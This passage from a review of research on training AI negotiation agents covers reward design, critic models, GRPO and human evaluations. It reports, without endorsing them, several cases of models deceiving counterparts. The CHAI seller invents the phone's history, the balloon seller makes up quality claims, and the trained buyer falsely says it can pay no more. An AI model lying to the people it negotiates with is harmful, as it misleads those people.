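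The people also rated the agents afterwards. They were more satisfied with the outcome, and liked the agent more, when it had trained with the fairness reward. Among the self-interested agents, the one trained with a self-interested partner got the best ratings. A points total from a single negotiation doesn't measure satisfaction or liking, but both could matter to a business that wants customers to return.

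Chawla and colleagues also tried training one agent against several kinds of partner, but found the training unstable. They suspect the conversations were too short for the agent to work out which kind of partner it was facing.

### Teaching the training partner to respond

In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) improved the partner during training instead of choosing a tougher one in advance. They borrowed a format from *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) that separates the choice of a move from its wording. Kwon and colleagues' agents exchange only five kinds of move: propose, insist, agree, disagree and end.

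Kwon and colleagues first train the partner model to imitate human negotiations, as in the 2017 work. As the learner explores, it makes moves that are missing from the partner's training data and that the partner can't answer sensibly. The researchers score each negotiation by the learner's move to which the partner model assigns the lowest probability. They select the 500 most surprising negotiations, and an expert takes over the partner's side and plays them to the end. The partner then trains on the expert's replies before the learner faces it again. For instance, if the learner keeps repeating one unfair proposal, the expert can show the partner how to refuse.

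In one simulated negotiation, a learner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning kept demanding every item, and both sides scored zero. In the same scenario, Kwon and colleagues' agent asked for everything except one hat and got it, winning 9 to 2. That deal is hardly fair, but it is Pareto-optimal, as an efficient even split would be. The paper nevertheless treats higher Pareto-optimality as a sign of more equitable bargaining.

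In the human test, 101 people on Prolific each negotiated with all the agents. Kwon and colleagues' agent did better relative to its human partners than an agent trained by alternating imitation and reinforcement learning did. Its deals were also more often Pareto-optimal than those of the agent trained by reinforcement learning alone, which reached fewer agreements. Participants rated Kwon and colleagues' agent and the alternating one fairest and most effective, and most wanted those two to represent them.

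All the agents scored lower on average than the people they faced. Most had first learned from a deliberately poor selection of human dialogues, which would explain some of the gap. But the expert had learned to imitate the full set, and people outscored it too. Kwon and colleagues infer that people bargain more aggressively than the collected dialogues suggest. If so, even an agent that imitated those dialogues perfectly would not bargain hard enough to be a good training partner. The expert's weakness also limits the test of the method, because the expert stood in for the human advisers that Kwon and colleagues eventually want to use.

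Their main measure of self-interest, the agent's score minus its partner's, is also flawed. Like Liao and colleagues' zero-sum reward, it counts a failure to reach a deal the same as an even deal. An agent that usually loses by 2 points can therefore raise its average by failing to reach a deal more often. The participants earned a flat hourly rate of $9.50, so their scores may not have mattered much to them.

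### Learning from recorded haggling

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trains a seller without a simulated partner. It uses **offline reinforcement learning**, in which the agent learns from a fixed collection of past conversations and does no new negotiating during training. He and colleagues collected the conversations by having people haggle over items from 6,682 advertisements on Craigslist, a classified-advertising site.

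The system uses a language model, GPT-2, to write possible replies and a second network to estimate the reward that each reply will eventually bring. If a recorded reply ended the conversation, training moves the estimate for that reply towards the reward that followed. Otherwise, training moves it towards the estimate for the best reply available at the next turn.

The network may greatly overestimate the value of a reply that nobody in the data tried and choose it as the "best reply", and training includes no partner whose refusal would correct the mistake. Verma and colleagues therefore limit the comparison to replies generated by GPT-2 after training on the human conversations and, in the simplest version, to prices between 70% and 100% of the last offer. When the agent negotiates, it combines five candidate messages with five prices and picks from the 25 results, favouring those with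 high estimated values.

The reward also penalizes failure heavily. A sale at the full list price earns 10 points, a sale at half price earns 5, and a rejection loses 20. Suppose the seller is sure it can sell at 70% of the list price. Holding out for 90% is worthwhile only if the buyer is more than 93% likely to accept. If a rejection scored zero instead, 78% would be enough.

Verma and colleagues tested their sellers on five buyer programs. The version with the highest deal rate reached a deal in 88.7% of its negotiations and averaged 67% of the list price, counting failures as zero. GPT-2 trained only to imitate the conversations reached a deal in 32.9% and averaged 21% of the list price. A seller from He and colleagues, trained to get the best price, was much more erratic. It always sold at full price to two of the buyers, but reached a deal in only 1%, 0% and 11% of its negotiations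 with the other three. The 11% was with a buyer trained for the same goal, and the two tended to deadlock. Another of He and colleagues' sellers averaged 66% of the list price, almost as much as Verma and colleagues' best.

The human test was much smaller and used different measures. Sixteen people each had two conversations with each of three agents, and rated them for fluency, coherence, relevance and human-likeness. They found Verma and colleagues' agent the most natural conversation partner, giving it a total of 15.8 out of 20, compared with 12.8 for plain GPT-2 and 11.3 for He and colleagues' price-maximising seller. But Verma and colleagues report no prices or deal rates from these conversations, so the test doesn't show whether their agent avoided the failures of 2017.

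One sample conversation also shows a risk of judging a seller by how convincing it sounds. When a buyer asked about a used phone, the agent said it had bought the phone new and used it for "just a month", though neither detail was in the advertisement. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward encourages the agent to be truthful.

An agent trained offline can learn only from the dialogues it is given. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) argues that earlier offline methods fail on tasks such as persuasion without carefully chosen data, and adds generated dialogues to fill the gaps. For negotiation, the most useful missing examples would probably be of people refusing bad offers, since refusals are scarce when most recorded conversations end in a deal.

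### Current models and human partners

Few recently trained negotiators have been tested against people. Liao and colleagues ran such tests in 2024, with models whose two sides had trained together. Liu and colleagues tested their buyer against hostile sellers, but those sellers were language models. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, returned to the game of books, hats and balls with a model of four billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its average score in automated tests from 0.583 to 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained buyers to haggle over prices. After training, 78% of opening offers were below the buyer's own target price, up from 3%. Given the 2017 results, it is unclear whether people would keep talking after such openings.

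Current models can apparently be as soft as the old imitation model. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* describes a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $350 and got a counter-offer of $375. The buyer then lowered its offer below $350 and still got a deal. According to the 2025 paper, such moves would probably stall with a human seller, but this is a judgement rather than a measured result.

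People and models also settle on different prices. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people bargaining over a price agreed on about $230,000, the midpoint between the two reservation prices. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended towards $225,000, the seller's minimum, whichever role they played. A buyer trained against such a seller could learn to demand the whole surplus and then have to negotiate with people who expect half of it.

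In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) try to bring human judgement back into training with a dataset based on human preferences, which they use both to prompt and to fine-tune models. They report substantially better bargaining. Their measures, such as the agent's utility and negotiating power, assess agreement with human preferences only indirectly, so they are a weak substitute for seeing whether people accept the deals.

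In a classroom exercise in *PieArena* (2026), students playing sellers reached agreement with a language-model buyer in 92.1% of 89 completed sessions, compared with 57.2% for the toughest 2017 agent. The game and setting differed from those used with the 2017 agent, and the exercise compared two configurations of an agent, so it provides little evidence about the effect of negotiation training.

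*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in a multiplayer trading game. The statistical agents captured the most surplus, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models earned similar amounts, but people kept closer to fair exchanges and the models made more concessions.

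People may also behave differently when they know they are bargaining with a machine. Lewis and colleagues told participants that they were talking to other people, and few seemed to realize that they weren't. A business that discloses its use of AI can't count on the same reactions. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) designed a laboratory experiment to study this question in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* Participants exchange up to three rounds of offers with either a person or a GPT-based agent. In one condition, the agent's earnings may go to another participant, so refusing its offer can cost that person money.

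## Criticism and scoring by another language model

Few researchers can afford to have people judge every negotiation in a training run. A language model can read thousands of transcripts cheaply, so it can coach or grade the negotiator instead. Its judgement depends on the researchers' instructions, which can favour a negotiator that pushes harder or one that gives way.

### The balloon game

In the balloon game that Fu and colleagues tested in 2023, the seller always starts by asking for $20 and the buyer always responds by offering $10. The researchers scripted these two lines to keep the final prices within a comparable range, and the models haggle freely after that. A GPT-3.5 moderator reads the last four turns and classifies the game as a deal, a failure or still in progress. After each game, the critic model gives the learner three suggestions based on all the learner's games so far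 and any earlier advice. The learner acknowledges the suggestions before playing again.

The critic is always the same model as the learner, so a Claude seller gets advice from Claude. Every learner negotiates against GPT-3.5, so only a GPT-3.5 learner plays against a copy of itself.

In one example, a Claude-instant seller sold the balloon for $16. Its critic told it to stress the balloon's quality and rarity, build rapport with the buyer, and be willing to walk away. In the next game the seller talked about high-quality latex and expert artisans, said that $15 wouldn't cover its costs, and got $17. The scripted opening had described only "a good balloon", so the seller probably made up the rest.

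Fu and colleagues left two models out of the main experiments. Cohere's model couldn't play the game. As a seller, it refused $10 and then offered to accept $8. AI21's Jurassic-2 could play but repeated its old strategy whatever the critic wrote. For three of the remaining models, they compared average selling prices over 500 games before and after the critic's advice. They also tested advice written by people in place of the critic's.

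| Seller | Before advice | After the critic's advice | After human-written tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $16.26 | $17.03 | $16.83 |
| Claude-instant | $14.74 | $15.98 | $16.33 |
| Claude-v1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 | $16.89 |

The paper reports gains of $0.77 for the GPT-3.5 seller and $1.24 for the Claude-instant seller in one place, but $1.00 and $1.70 in another. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

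Buyers were harder to improve unless the model was strong. With advice, the two weaker models lowered the average price by only $0.20 and $0.50, while Claude-v1.3 lowered it by $1.20 and GPT-4 by $3.00. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (2024), which used real product prices from Amazon, also found buying much harder than selling, but in that study larger models were not much better at buying.

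Fu and colleagues then let the advice accumulate over five games and repeated the sequence 200 times. All four sellers raised their prices at least once, and their deal rates fell as they did. Among the buyers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 kept getting better prices, Claude-v1.3 stopped improving after about three games, and Claude-instant never improved. Buyers also closed fewer deals as their prices fell. GPT-4 managed the trade-off best, with both a lower price and a higher deal rate than GPT-3.5.

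The learners' messages grew longer from game to game. Claude-v1.3 wrote more than GPT-4 but got worse prices and fewer deals, which Fu and colleagues take to mean that GPT-4's extra words were "more strategic". But nobody tested GPT-4 with shorter messages, so it may have been the better negotiator at any length.

### Higher prices and fewer deals

The researchers scripted the first offers, so advice could not change the opening demand. A seller could get tougher only afterwards, by conceding more slowly or by refusing a final offer it would previously have accepted. The game also has no stated reservation prices, so surplus shares cannot be calculated. The nearest equivalent is how far the price rose from $10 towards $20, which went from 54% to 70% of the way for the Claude-v1.3 seller.

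Part of such a rise can come from lost deals, because the average price leaves out failed games. Suppose a seller plays 100 games, in which 60 buyers will pay up to $17 and 40 will pay up to $13. At first the seller accepts every final offer and averages $15.40. After advice about walking away, it refuses the $13 offers and closes only the 60 games at $17. Its average price rises by $1.60, although no buyer pays more. If the balloon is worth $10 to the seller, its average gain over all 100 games falls from $5.40 to $4.20.

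The real sellers probably did get higher prices from some buyers, as in the $16 and $17 example. Whether they earned more overall depends on how many deals they lost and what an unsold balloon is worth, which the game doesn't specify. If it is still worth $10, a seller whose average price rises from $15.40 to $16.98 earns more as long as it keeps more than 77% of its former deals. If an unsold balloon is worth nothing, the seller has to keep more than 91%. The critic's instructions set a more favourable price as the goal and don't mention the deal rate, so it isn't surprising that learners who followed the advice lost deals. Fu and colleagues suggest that later research should optimise the overall gain.

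The deal rates are also uncertain. The moderator was better at recognising deals than failures, and the researchers corrected its prompt until it was right about 90% of the time. The example settings Fu published with the *GPT-Bargaining* code include a limit of 10 rounds, apparently on the exchanges within a game, so some failures may be long conversations that reached the limit. Neither problem easily explains why the sellers' deal rates kept falling over five games, although longer haggling would reach the limit more often.

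### Advice and goals

The human-written tips are a useful check on how much the critic contributed. Fu and colleagues wrote ten tips in advance and drew three at random, whatever had happened in the previous game. Averaged over the three sellers, the tips raised the price by $1.22 and the critic's advice by $1.20. So there is little sign that it helped to have a model read the transcript and tailor its suggestions. (A person who had read the transcript might have written better tips.)

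The experiment has no condition in which the learner plays again without advice. The learner also sees its previous game, and in the published example its acknowledgement ends with a promise to sell for more than $16. A seller with that target might hold out longer even without the advice about expert artisans.

Oh and colleagues came closer to separating the two, with models up to late 2025. Instead of a critic, they put a reward formula in the buyer's prompt:

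reward = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × match.

Negotiation power is the fraction of the gap between the seller's first offer and the seller's cost that the buyer negotiates off the price. Match measures how similar the purchase is to the product the buyer wanted, and is 1 if they are the same. The weights come from a survey in which Mechanical Turk workers chose between pairs of negotiations. They add up to about 3, the highest possible reward. The buyer has to guess the seller's cost to use the formula.

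Suppose a seller first asks $550 for a camera that cost it $400, and the buyer's limit is $500. Under the survey-based formula, the buyer's reward is 1.40 for a deal at $500, 2.20 for a deal at $450, and 0 for no deal. A buyer that could have the camera for $500 should therefore hold out for $450 only if the seller is more than 64% likely to agree. If the reward were based on surplus share alone, a deal at $500 would be worth nothing, so the buyer would risk nothing by holding out. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid ending without a deal.

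Oh and colleagues compared this prompt with two alternatives. One was an ordinary prompt that asks the buyer to think before it acts. The other was a fixed schedule from *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* that raises the buyer's offer from 50% to 100% of its budget. The seller was DeepSeek-v3.2. The table gives each buyer's deal rate, then its average saving below budget, counting negotiations without a deal as zero.

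| Buyer | Ordinary prompt | Reward formula | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.6%, $22.50 | 99.1%, $30.70 | 50.4%, $25.10 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 100%, $14.40 | 99.8%, $24.10 | 12.2%, $6.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8%, $6.10 | 99.8%, $19.60 | 67.1%, $40.60 |

Unlike the sellers of 2023, these buyers got better prices with almost no loss of deals. They had a lot of room to improve, since the budget averaged about $300 and the Sonnet buyer with the ordinary prompt spent nearly all of it. For Sonnet, though, the fixed schedule saved twice as much per attempt as the formula did, even though a third of the negotiations failed, and it scored higher on the formula itself (1.86 against 1.78). These dollar averages cover nine products from cups to cameras, so the expensive ones probably dominate them.

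In another experiment, Oh and colleagues left out the formula and advised the buyer to estimate the seller's lowest acceptable price, judge how flexible the seller was, and consider how it might react to the next offer. On single products, this advice raised a GPT-4o buyer's average score from 1.12 to 1.64, compared with 1.61 for the formula and 1.65 for both together. The advice also scored slightly higher than the formula for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and for both models when the seller had several products to offer.

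This suggests that good advice can help as much as a precise goal, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two. Another model wrote the advice after reading negotiations by buyers that already had the formula. The formula prompt also contains advice, such as assuming a low cost for the seller, and seems to lead buyers towards the same kind of reasoning. In a sample of ten negotiations per prompt, 26% of the sentences in the buyer's private reasoning were about the seller's costs, profits or likely moves with the formula, compared with 2% with the ordinary prompt. Every buyer also had the goal of bargaining from the start, so the experiment doesn't test advice without a goal.

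Feedback of this kind doesn't always make a buyer tougher. In the group's earlier paper, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, it raised GPT-4o-mini's deal rate by about 14 percentage points but its average score by only 0.05. Since a failed negotiation scores zero, the extra deals alone should have raised the average by more than that, so the buyer was probably agreeing to worse terms. Fine-tuning on dialogues that the survey participants preferred similarly emphasized agreement. It made almost no difference to a 20-billion-parameter model haggling over a single product, but with several products on offer, it raised the model's deal rate from 65% to 93% and its score from 0.99 to 1.46.

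### Rewarding a requested style

A judging model can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 this way to train negotiators against a fixed partner in the game of books, hats and balls. The user describes a style by giving three example negotiations, each labeled yes or no with a short explanation of why it does or doesn't fit. After every training game, GPT-3 receives the examples and the new negotiation and outputs yes or no for whether the learner showed that style. The reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

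The researchers also wrote an exact rule for each style and used it to check GPT-3's answers, but they never showed GPT-3 the rules. The table gives the deal rate and the learner's average score minus its partner's.

| Style | Rule | Score relative to partner | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | +0.17 | 98% |
| Push-over | Scores less than its partner | −2.95 | 100% |
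| Competitive | Scores more than its partner | +2.92 | 88% |
| Stubborn | Keeps making the same proposal | +1.36 | 82% |

The push-over and competitive agents ended up almost equally far from an even split, in opposite directions. Kwon and colleagues trained both with the same judge and method and changed only the examples, so the requested style must account for the difference. This is the best evidence that a negotiator's goal determines whether it demands more. The balloon game is consistent with this, since the critic was helping a seller already instructed to get a high price. Advice can make a negotiator better at pursuing its goal, as it did for Oh and colleagues' buyers, but a critic with the opposite instructions could presumably have taught the balloon seller to give discounts.

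The definition of success also affects how much risk an agent takes. The competitive agent gains nothing from a failed negotiation, because a score of 0 to 0 doesn't put it ahead. It also gains no more from winning 10 to 0 than from winning 6 to 5, so it has no reason to endanger a deal once it is ahead. The stubborn agent only has to repeat its proposal, so a negotiation that collapses after five identical proposals counts as a success. This may be why it had the lowest deal rate, though its results varied a lot between the three training runs.

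Kwon and colleagues also used GPT-3 to set an agent's minimum demand directly. In the ultimatum game, they trained responders to refuse any offer below a set share of the money, either 30% or 60%, by showing GPT-3 examples of acceptable and unacceptable splits. Ten examples without explanations were enough, as was one with an explanation. Across all the preferences they tried in this game, the trained responders made the intended choice about 90% of the time. A responder that only maximized its own money would accept any positive offer, so these minimums came entirely from the examples.

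Users differ in how hard they want an agent to bargain. In a pilot study, ten people each chose a style and labelled three negotiations for the judge. Four wanted an agent that was stubborn, competitive or ambitious, and four wanted one that was polite, considerate, compromising or a push-over. On a scale from 1 to 5 for matching the chosen style, they rated the resulting agents 3.7 and agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed 1.6. The participants watched the agents negotiate but didn't negotiate with them, so the ratings don't measure how well a stubborn agent would do with a person.

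### Scoring every message

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to reward each message for how much it contributed to the result. It trains agents on role-played social situations, including negotiations, in which each character has a private goal. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation, rates how well a character achieved its goal on a scale up to 10, and rates each message's contribution from 0 to 1. The message's score is the product of these two numbers, so a message rated 0.5 in a conversation rated 9 scores 4.5. GPT-4o also scores messages this way for how well the character maintained the relationship and how much it learned. The final reward is an average of the three scores after rescaling.

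A smaller model then learns to predict these rewards from the conversation up to each message. Its predictions serve as the reward while Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, trains with GRPO. The trained agent beat an agent trained only by imitation when GPT-4o could see how the conversation ended, with a goal score of 7.81 against 6.76. When GPT-4o scored each message from the preceding ones alone, the improvement disappeared and the score was 6.69.

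For negotiation, the most interesting result is that an agent rewarded only for maintaining the relationship got a goal score of 7.24, compared with 7.21 for an agent rewarded only for achieving its goal. Getting along with the other party may help an agent get what it wants, but GPT-4o may also score pleasant conversations too highly.

Human ratings give some support to both explanations. GPT-4o rated the agent trained with the combined reward 0.60 points higher than the one trained with the goal reward, but people rated it only 0.09 points higher. GPT-4o also rated the combined agent 0.97 points higher than an agent trained with an older method, while people rated it 0.48 points higher. Yu and colleagues argue that their agent has learned more than how to get high scores from one judge, because the improvement holds with five different judging models and five different partners. The human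 ratings suggest that the agent did improve on the older method, but they are much weaker evidence that rewarding relationships and knowledge on top of the goal helps. People may also use a narrower range of the scale than GPT-4o does, which would partly explain the smaller differences.

A high goal score doesn't necessarily mean a large demand. A seller whose goal is only to sell can achieve it at a low price, and GPT-4o could still give that seller full marks. Tabacof and Joglekar instead calculate their seller's reward from the final contract. They avoid scoring individual turns because the scores would reflect the judge's assumptions about strategy, and they want the seller to learn strategy for itself.

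### Rewarding agreement

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to train for agreement between people with different values. In one of its 1,100 invented dilemmas, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One copy of Qwen3-14B argues for confidentiality and the other for justice, and they have seven turns to agree. Only one copy learns at each step, but the other is a copy of the current model, so it improves as the learner does.

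GPT-4o-mini decides whether the negotiators have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have, it scores the learner's summary of the plan from 0 to 5, using criteria such as benevolence and the ability to act. If they haven't, the reward is zero. During training, the share of negotiations ending in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons where its verdict didn't depend on the order of the answers.

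The model earns no reward for getting its own way, so it loses nothing by giving up its position as long as the judge likes the plan. It also gains nothing by holding out for a better plan unless it can still finish within seven turns. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may be a sign of "premature compromise", and recommend measuring how well the solutions meet each side's objectives. In the therapist's case, the trained model proposed guiding the client to confess voluntarily, and GPT-5.2 preferred this to the original model's plan for an anonymous confession through a lawyer. Neither plan covers a client who refuses to confess, the case in which the two sides would have to bargain.

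## Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent

When two models agree on a price, a program can work out how they split the surplus, so training on prices needs no judge. In 2026, several groups trained negotiators on rewards calculated this way. Most of the negotiators learned to bargain harder, but in one study reinforcement learning undid the tougher habits that the models had learned by imitation.

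### How the algorithm learns from a group of attempts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns each attempt's reward into a score called its **advantage**. In the version that Bergemann and colleagues use, with eight attempts at each scenario, an attempt that earns a reward of Rᵢ has an advantage of

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation + 0.0001).

The small constant prevents division by zero when all eight rewards are equal. Every token the model wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, whether in the opening offer or a closing thank-you. Clipping keeps each step small by giving no further credit for moving a token's probability more than 20% in the favoured direction.

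This comparison does not reward a buyer for getting an easy scenario, unlike the running average that Lewis and colleagues used in 2017.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make the algorithm reinforce a small gain almost as strongly as a large one. If seven attempts earn 0.40 and one earns 0.80, the best attempt has an advantage of 2.64. If the best attempt earns only 0.41, its advantage is still 2.57.

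Suppose seven attempts close at the same price, one ends without a deal, and the reward depends only on the outcome. The failed attempt has an advantage of about −2.6 whether the seven deals captured 5% of the surplus or 90%, so training discourages the failure equally strongly in both cases.

### How a flat reward can hide deadlock

Suppose one buyer closes 90% of its negotiations and captures 25% of the surplus in each deal, while another closes 25% and captures 90%. If the payoff for no deal is zero, both average 0.225 per negotiation. A buyer that closes 45% of its negotiations at half the surplus has the same average. During training, a buyer could therefore drift from closing most of its negotiations, through this middle case, to failing to close most of them, without any change in its average reward.

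Counting failures as zero, the seller's average share of the surplus would fall from 0.675 with the easy-going buyer to 0.025 with the tough one. A no-deal penalty of 0.3 would also separate the two buyers, giving the easy-going one an average reward of 0.195 and the tough one an average of 0. Without such a penalty, researchers can detect the drift only by tracking the deal rate as well as the reward.

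A buyer in near-deadlock can still learn. If two of its eight attempts close at 0.9 and six fail, each deal has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes whatever the buyer did in those two deals more likely, perhaps a better-timed concession or a more convincing message. The buyer may therefore recover its deal rate without lowering its demand much.

### A buyer that learned to open low

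Liu and colleagues observed a plateau of this kind. Their buyer and seller both start as Qwen3-30B, and they train only the buyer, with no imitation stage. The two have six rounds to agree on a price for a product from a dataset of Amazon prices, with 802 products for training and 128 for testing. Each reply contains private reasoning, a message and a formal move, and the other side sees only the message and the move. A program blocks any move in which the seller would go below its cost, so the buyer cannot profit from such mistakes.

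Each update uses eight negotiations for each of 64 products, so the run of 60 updates covers about 31,000 negotiations. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero, so training did not penalize the buyer for drifting from the original model's wording and prices.

The reward for a deal is the buyer's share of the surplus. In one example, a bottle of cologne has a list price of $70, the buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so paying $30 earns the buyer 0.79. Failing to reach a deal earns 0. An offer above the budget or a badly formatted reply ends the negotiation with a 1-point penalty.

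In some scenarios, the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget. Any deal the seller could accept then earns −1, so walking away is always better.

The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases:

- **Falling offers (updates 0–12).** The untrained buyer tended to open close to its budget. It quickly learned to open much lower, and it almost stopped exceeding its budget.
- **Deadlock (updates 12–20).** The opening offers became so low that the seller kept refusing. The deal rate fell to its lowest point in the run and conversations grew longer. The reward levelled off because a few very good deals made up for the many failures.
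- **Concession (updates 20–30).** The buyer raised its opening offers slightly. The deal rate recovered and the reward began to rise again.
- **Renewed aggression (updates 30–60).** The opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed at around 90%.

The first three phases are expected of a learner searching for its best response. It raises its demand until failures cancel out the gains, then backs off. The fourth phase is harder to explain because low opening offers had earlier caused deadlock. Liu and colleagues conclude that the buyer had become more persuasive.

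The cologne negotiation somewhat supports this. The untrained buyer opens at $50, hears a counter-offer of $60, and then offers its whole budget of $56, telling the seller that this is its maximum. The trained buyer opens at $10, demanding 140% of the surplus. It then offers $25, followed by $30, and falsely says it "can go no higher", though it has another $26 to spend. The seller accepts, mentioning in its private reasoning both the buyer's supposed limit and the "reasonable profit margin" that $30 leaves.

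The claim about the limit may have helped, but so may the concessions from $10 to $30. A low opening followed by well-timed concessions could keep the deal rate high even if the messages had no effect. The evidence from conversation length is mixed. Liu and colleagues write that conversations grow longer in the last phase as the buyer talks the seller down, but also that conversations in scenarios with a surplus settle at a shorter length after the deadlock. Running the same offers without the messages would show how much the persuasion contributes.

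By the end of training, the buyer did very well against this seller on products it had not seen.

| Buyer | Reward | Deal rate | Surplus share in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.013 | 73.4% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 0.37 |

The trained buyer closed as many deals as GPT-5.4 and captured almost twice the share of the surplus. Unlike GPT-5.4, it had practised against this seller thousands of times. The seller is instructed to get a high price, but its only firm limit is that it can't sell below cost. A buyer that discovers how little profit such a seller will accept can safely demand most of the surplus.

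### A seller the buyer had not met

Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer with GPT-5.4 as the seller. The deal rate fell from 92% to 75.0%, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so the drop is too large to be chance.

Their figures for this test need correcting. They report 0.408 as both the trained buyer's reward and its surplus share in completed deals, but with a quarter of negotiations failing, that share would produce a reward of only 0.31. In the fuller results in their appendix, subtracting each buyer's rate of budget violations from its supposed share gives the reported reward to within about 0.01. The "share" therefore seems to be an average over all negotiations, with failures counted as zero. Dividing it by the deal rate gives a better estimate of the share in completed deals.

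| Buyer facing GPT-5.4 | Reward | Deal rate | Budget violations | Estimated share in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | −0.274 | 60.5% | 32.4% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.408 | 75.0% | 0% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.182 | 91.4% | 0% | 0.20 |

The trained buyer's tough bargaining still earned it more than GPT-5.4's safer approach, and would do so unless each failed negotiation cost it more than about 1.4 times the whole surplus. The seller did much worse against the trained buyer, averaging about 0.34 of the surplus compared with 0.73 against the GPT-5.4 buyer, counting failures as zero.

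After training, the buyer's deal rate with this unfamiliar seller rose from 60.5% to 75.0%, but most of the untrained buyer's failures were offers above its own budget. Impasses, the other kind of failure, rose from about 7% of negotiations to 25%, whereas with the seller used in training they fell from about 16% to 8%. Liu and colleagues describe the buyer's skills as generalising robustly, which is fair for its earnings but not for its ability to reach agreement.

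The researchers also tried three hostile sellers, which they created by adding a paragraph to the original seller's instructions. One begs for a higher price, one insults the buyer, and one refuses almost every offer.

| Seller's manner | Trained buyer: reward, deal rate | GPT-5.4 buyer: reward, deal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Begging | 0.695, 77% | 0.380, 89% |
| Insulting | 0.499, 73% | 0.227, 64% |
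| Unyielding | 0.117, 40% | 0.026, 7% |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives lower rewards for GPT-5.4 with the insulting and unyielding sellers, which would make the trained buyer's lead larger. With the unyielding seller, the trained buyer closed six times as many deals as GPT-5.4 did, so it had learned more than how to make higher demands. But all three sellers have the same weights as the training partner, so the buyer may have learned what makes this model give in, however it is told to behave.

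### Imitation made demands higher and reinforcement learning lowered them

Bergemann and colleagues got almost the opposite result. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, first to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Each model played buyer or seller at random. They kept the opponent fixed partly because two models trained together can settle into useless behaviour.

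The table gives the models' surplus share in completed deals, then their deal rate, after each stage. The tests used 400 scenarios with a surplus and GPT-4.1 as the other party.

| Learner | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 22%, 70% | 41%, 86% | 20%, 70% |
| 8B seller | 33%, 80% | 61%, 70% | 32%, 78% |
| 14B buyer | 23%, 97% | 45%, 72% | 22%, 96% |
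| 14B seller | 39%, 97% | 58%, 49% | 40%, 99% |

Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most cases, but it usually lowered the deal rate. The 14B seller went from closing almost every deal to closing fewer than half. Reinforcement learning then brought both measures back close to their starting values. The same pattern appeared against o3-mini, an opponent not used in training. Imitation raised the 14B seller's share from 33% to 61%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 38%. Its deal rate fell from 95% to 41%, then returned to 96%.

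The 8B buyer is the exception, because imitation raised both its deal rate and its share. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the original model was so weak that learning to negotiate coherently improved both.

Imitation also helped the buyers with cheap products, where the surplus is often small. In the 20% of scenarios with the lowest buyer limits, the 8B buyer captured 1.8% of the surplus against o3-mini before training and 31.5% after imitation. The gap in captured surplus between cheap and expensive products shrank from about 25 percentage points to 9. The buyer had apparently learned to scale its offers to an item's value instead of copying particular prices. Reinforcement learning widened the gap again, to about 23 points.

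### What the reward paid for

The explanation that Bergemann and colleagues give starts from the reward, which has four parts:

R = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × successful commands + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share.

Each part lies between 0 and 1, so the maximum is 2.5, and only 1 point of that depends on the price. The format score is the fraction of messages that contain a readable command, and the command score is the fraction of commands that run without an error. The consistency score measures whether the model avoids accepting a worse offer than one it rejected earlier and avoids proposing terms worse than those the other side has already turned down.

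A deal at any acceptable price adds to the reward, while walking away adds nothing. According to Bergemann and colleagues, this pushed the models towards closing deals and reduced the selectiveness they had learned by imitation.

A deal at a loss adds nothing to the reward either. In one of the paper's examples, a laptop buyer can pay at most $850 and the seller needs at least $1,100. A seller that accepts $850 loses $250. If its commands and the order of its offers are valid, it still earns 1.5 points, the same as if it had quit. When all eight attempts earn 1.5, the model learns nothing from them, so any general tendency to close deals carries over to scenarios where it should walk away.

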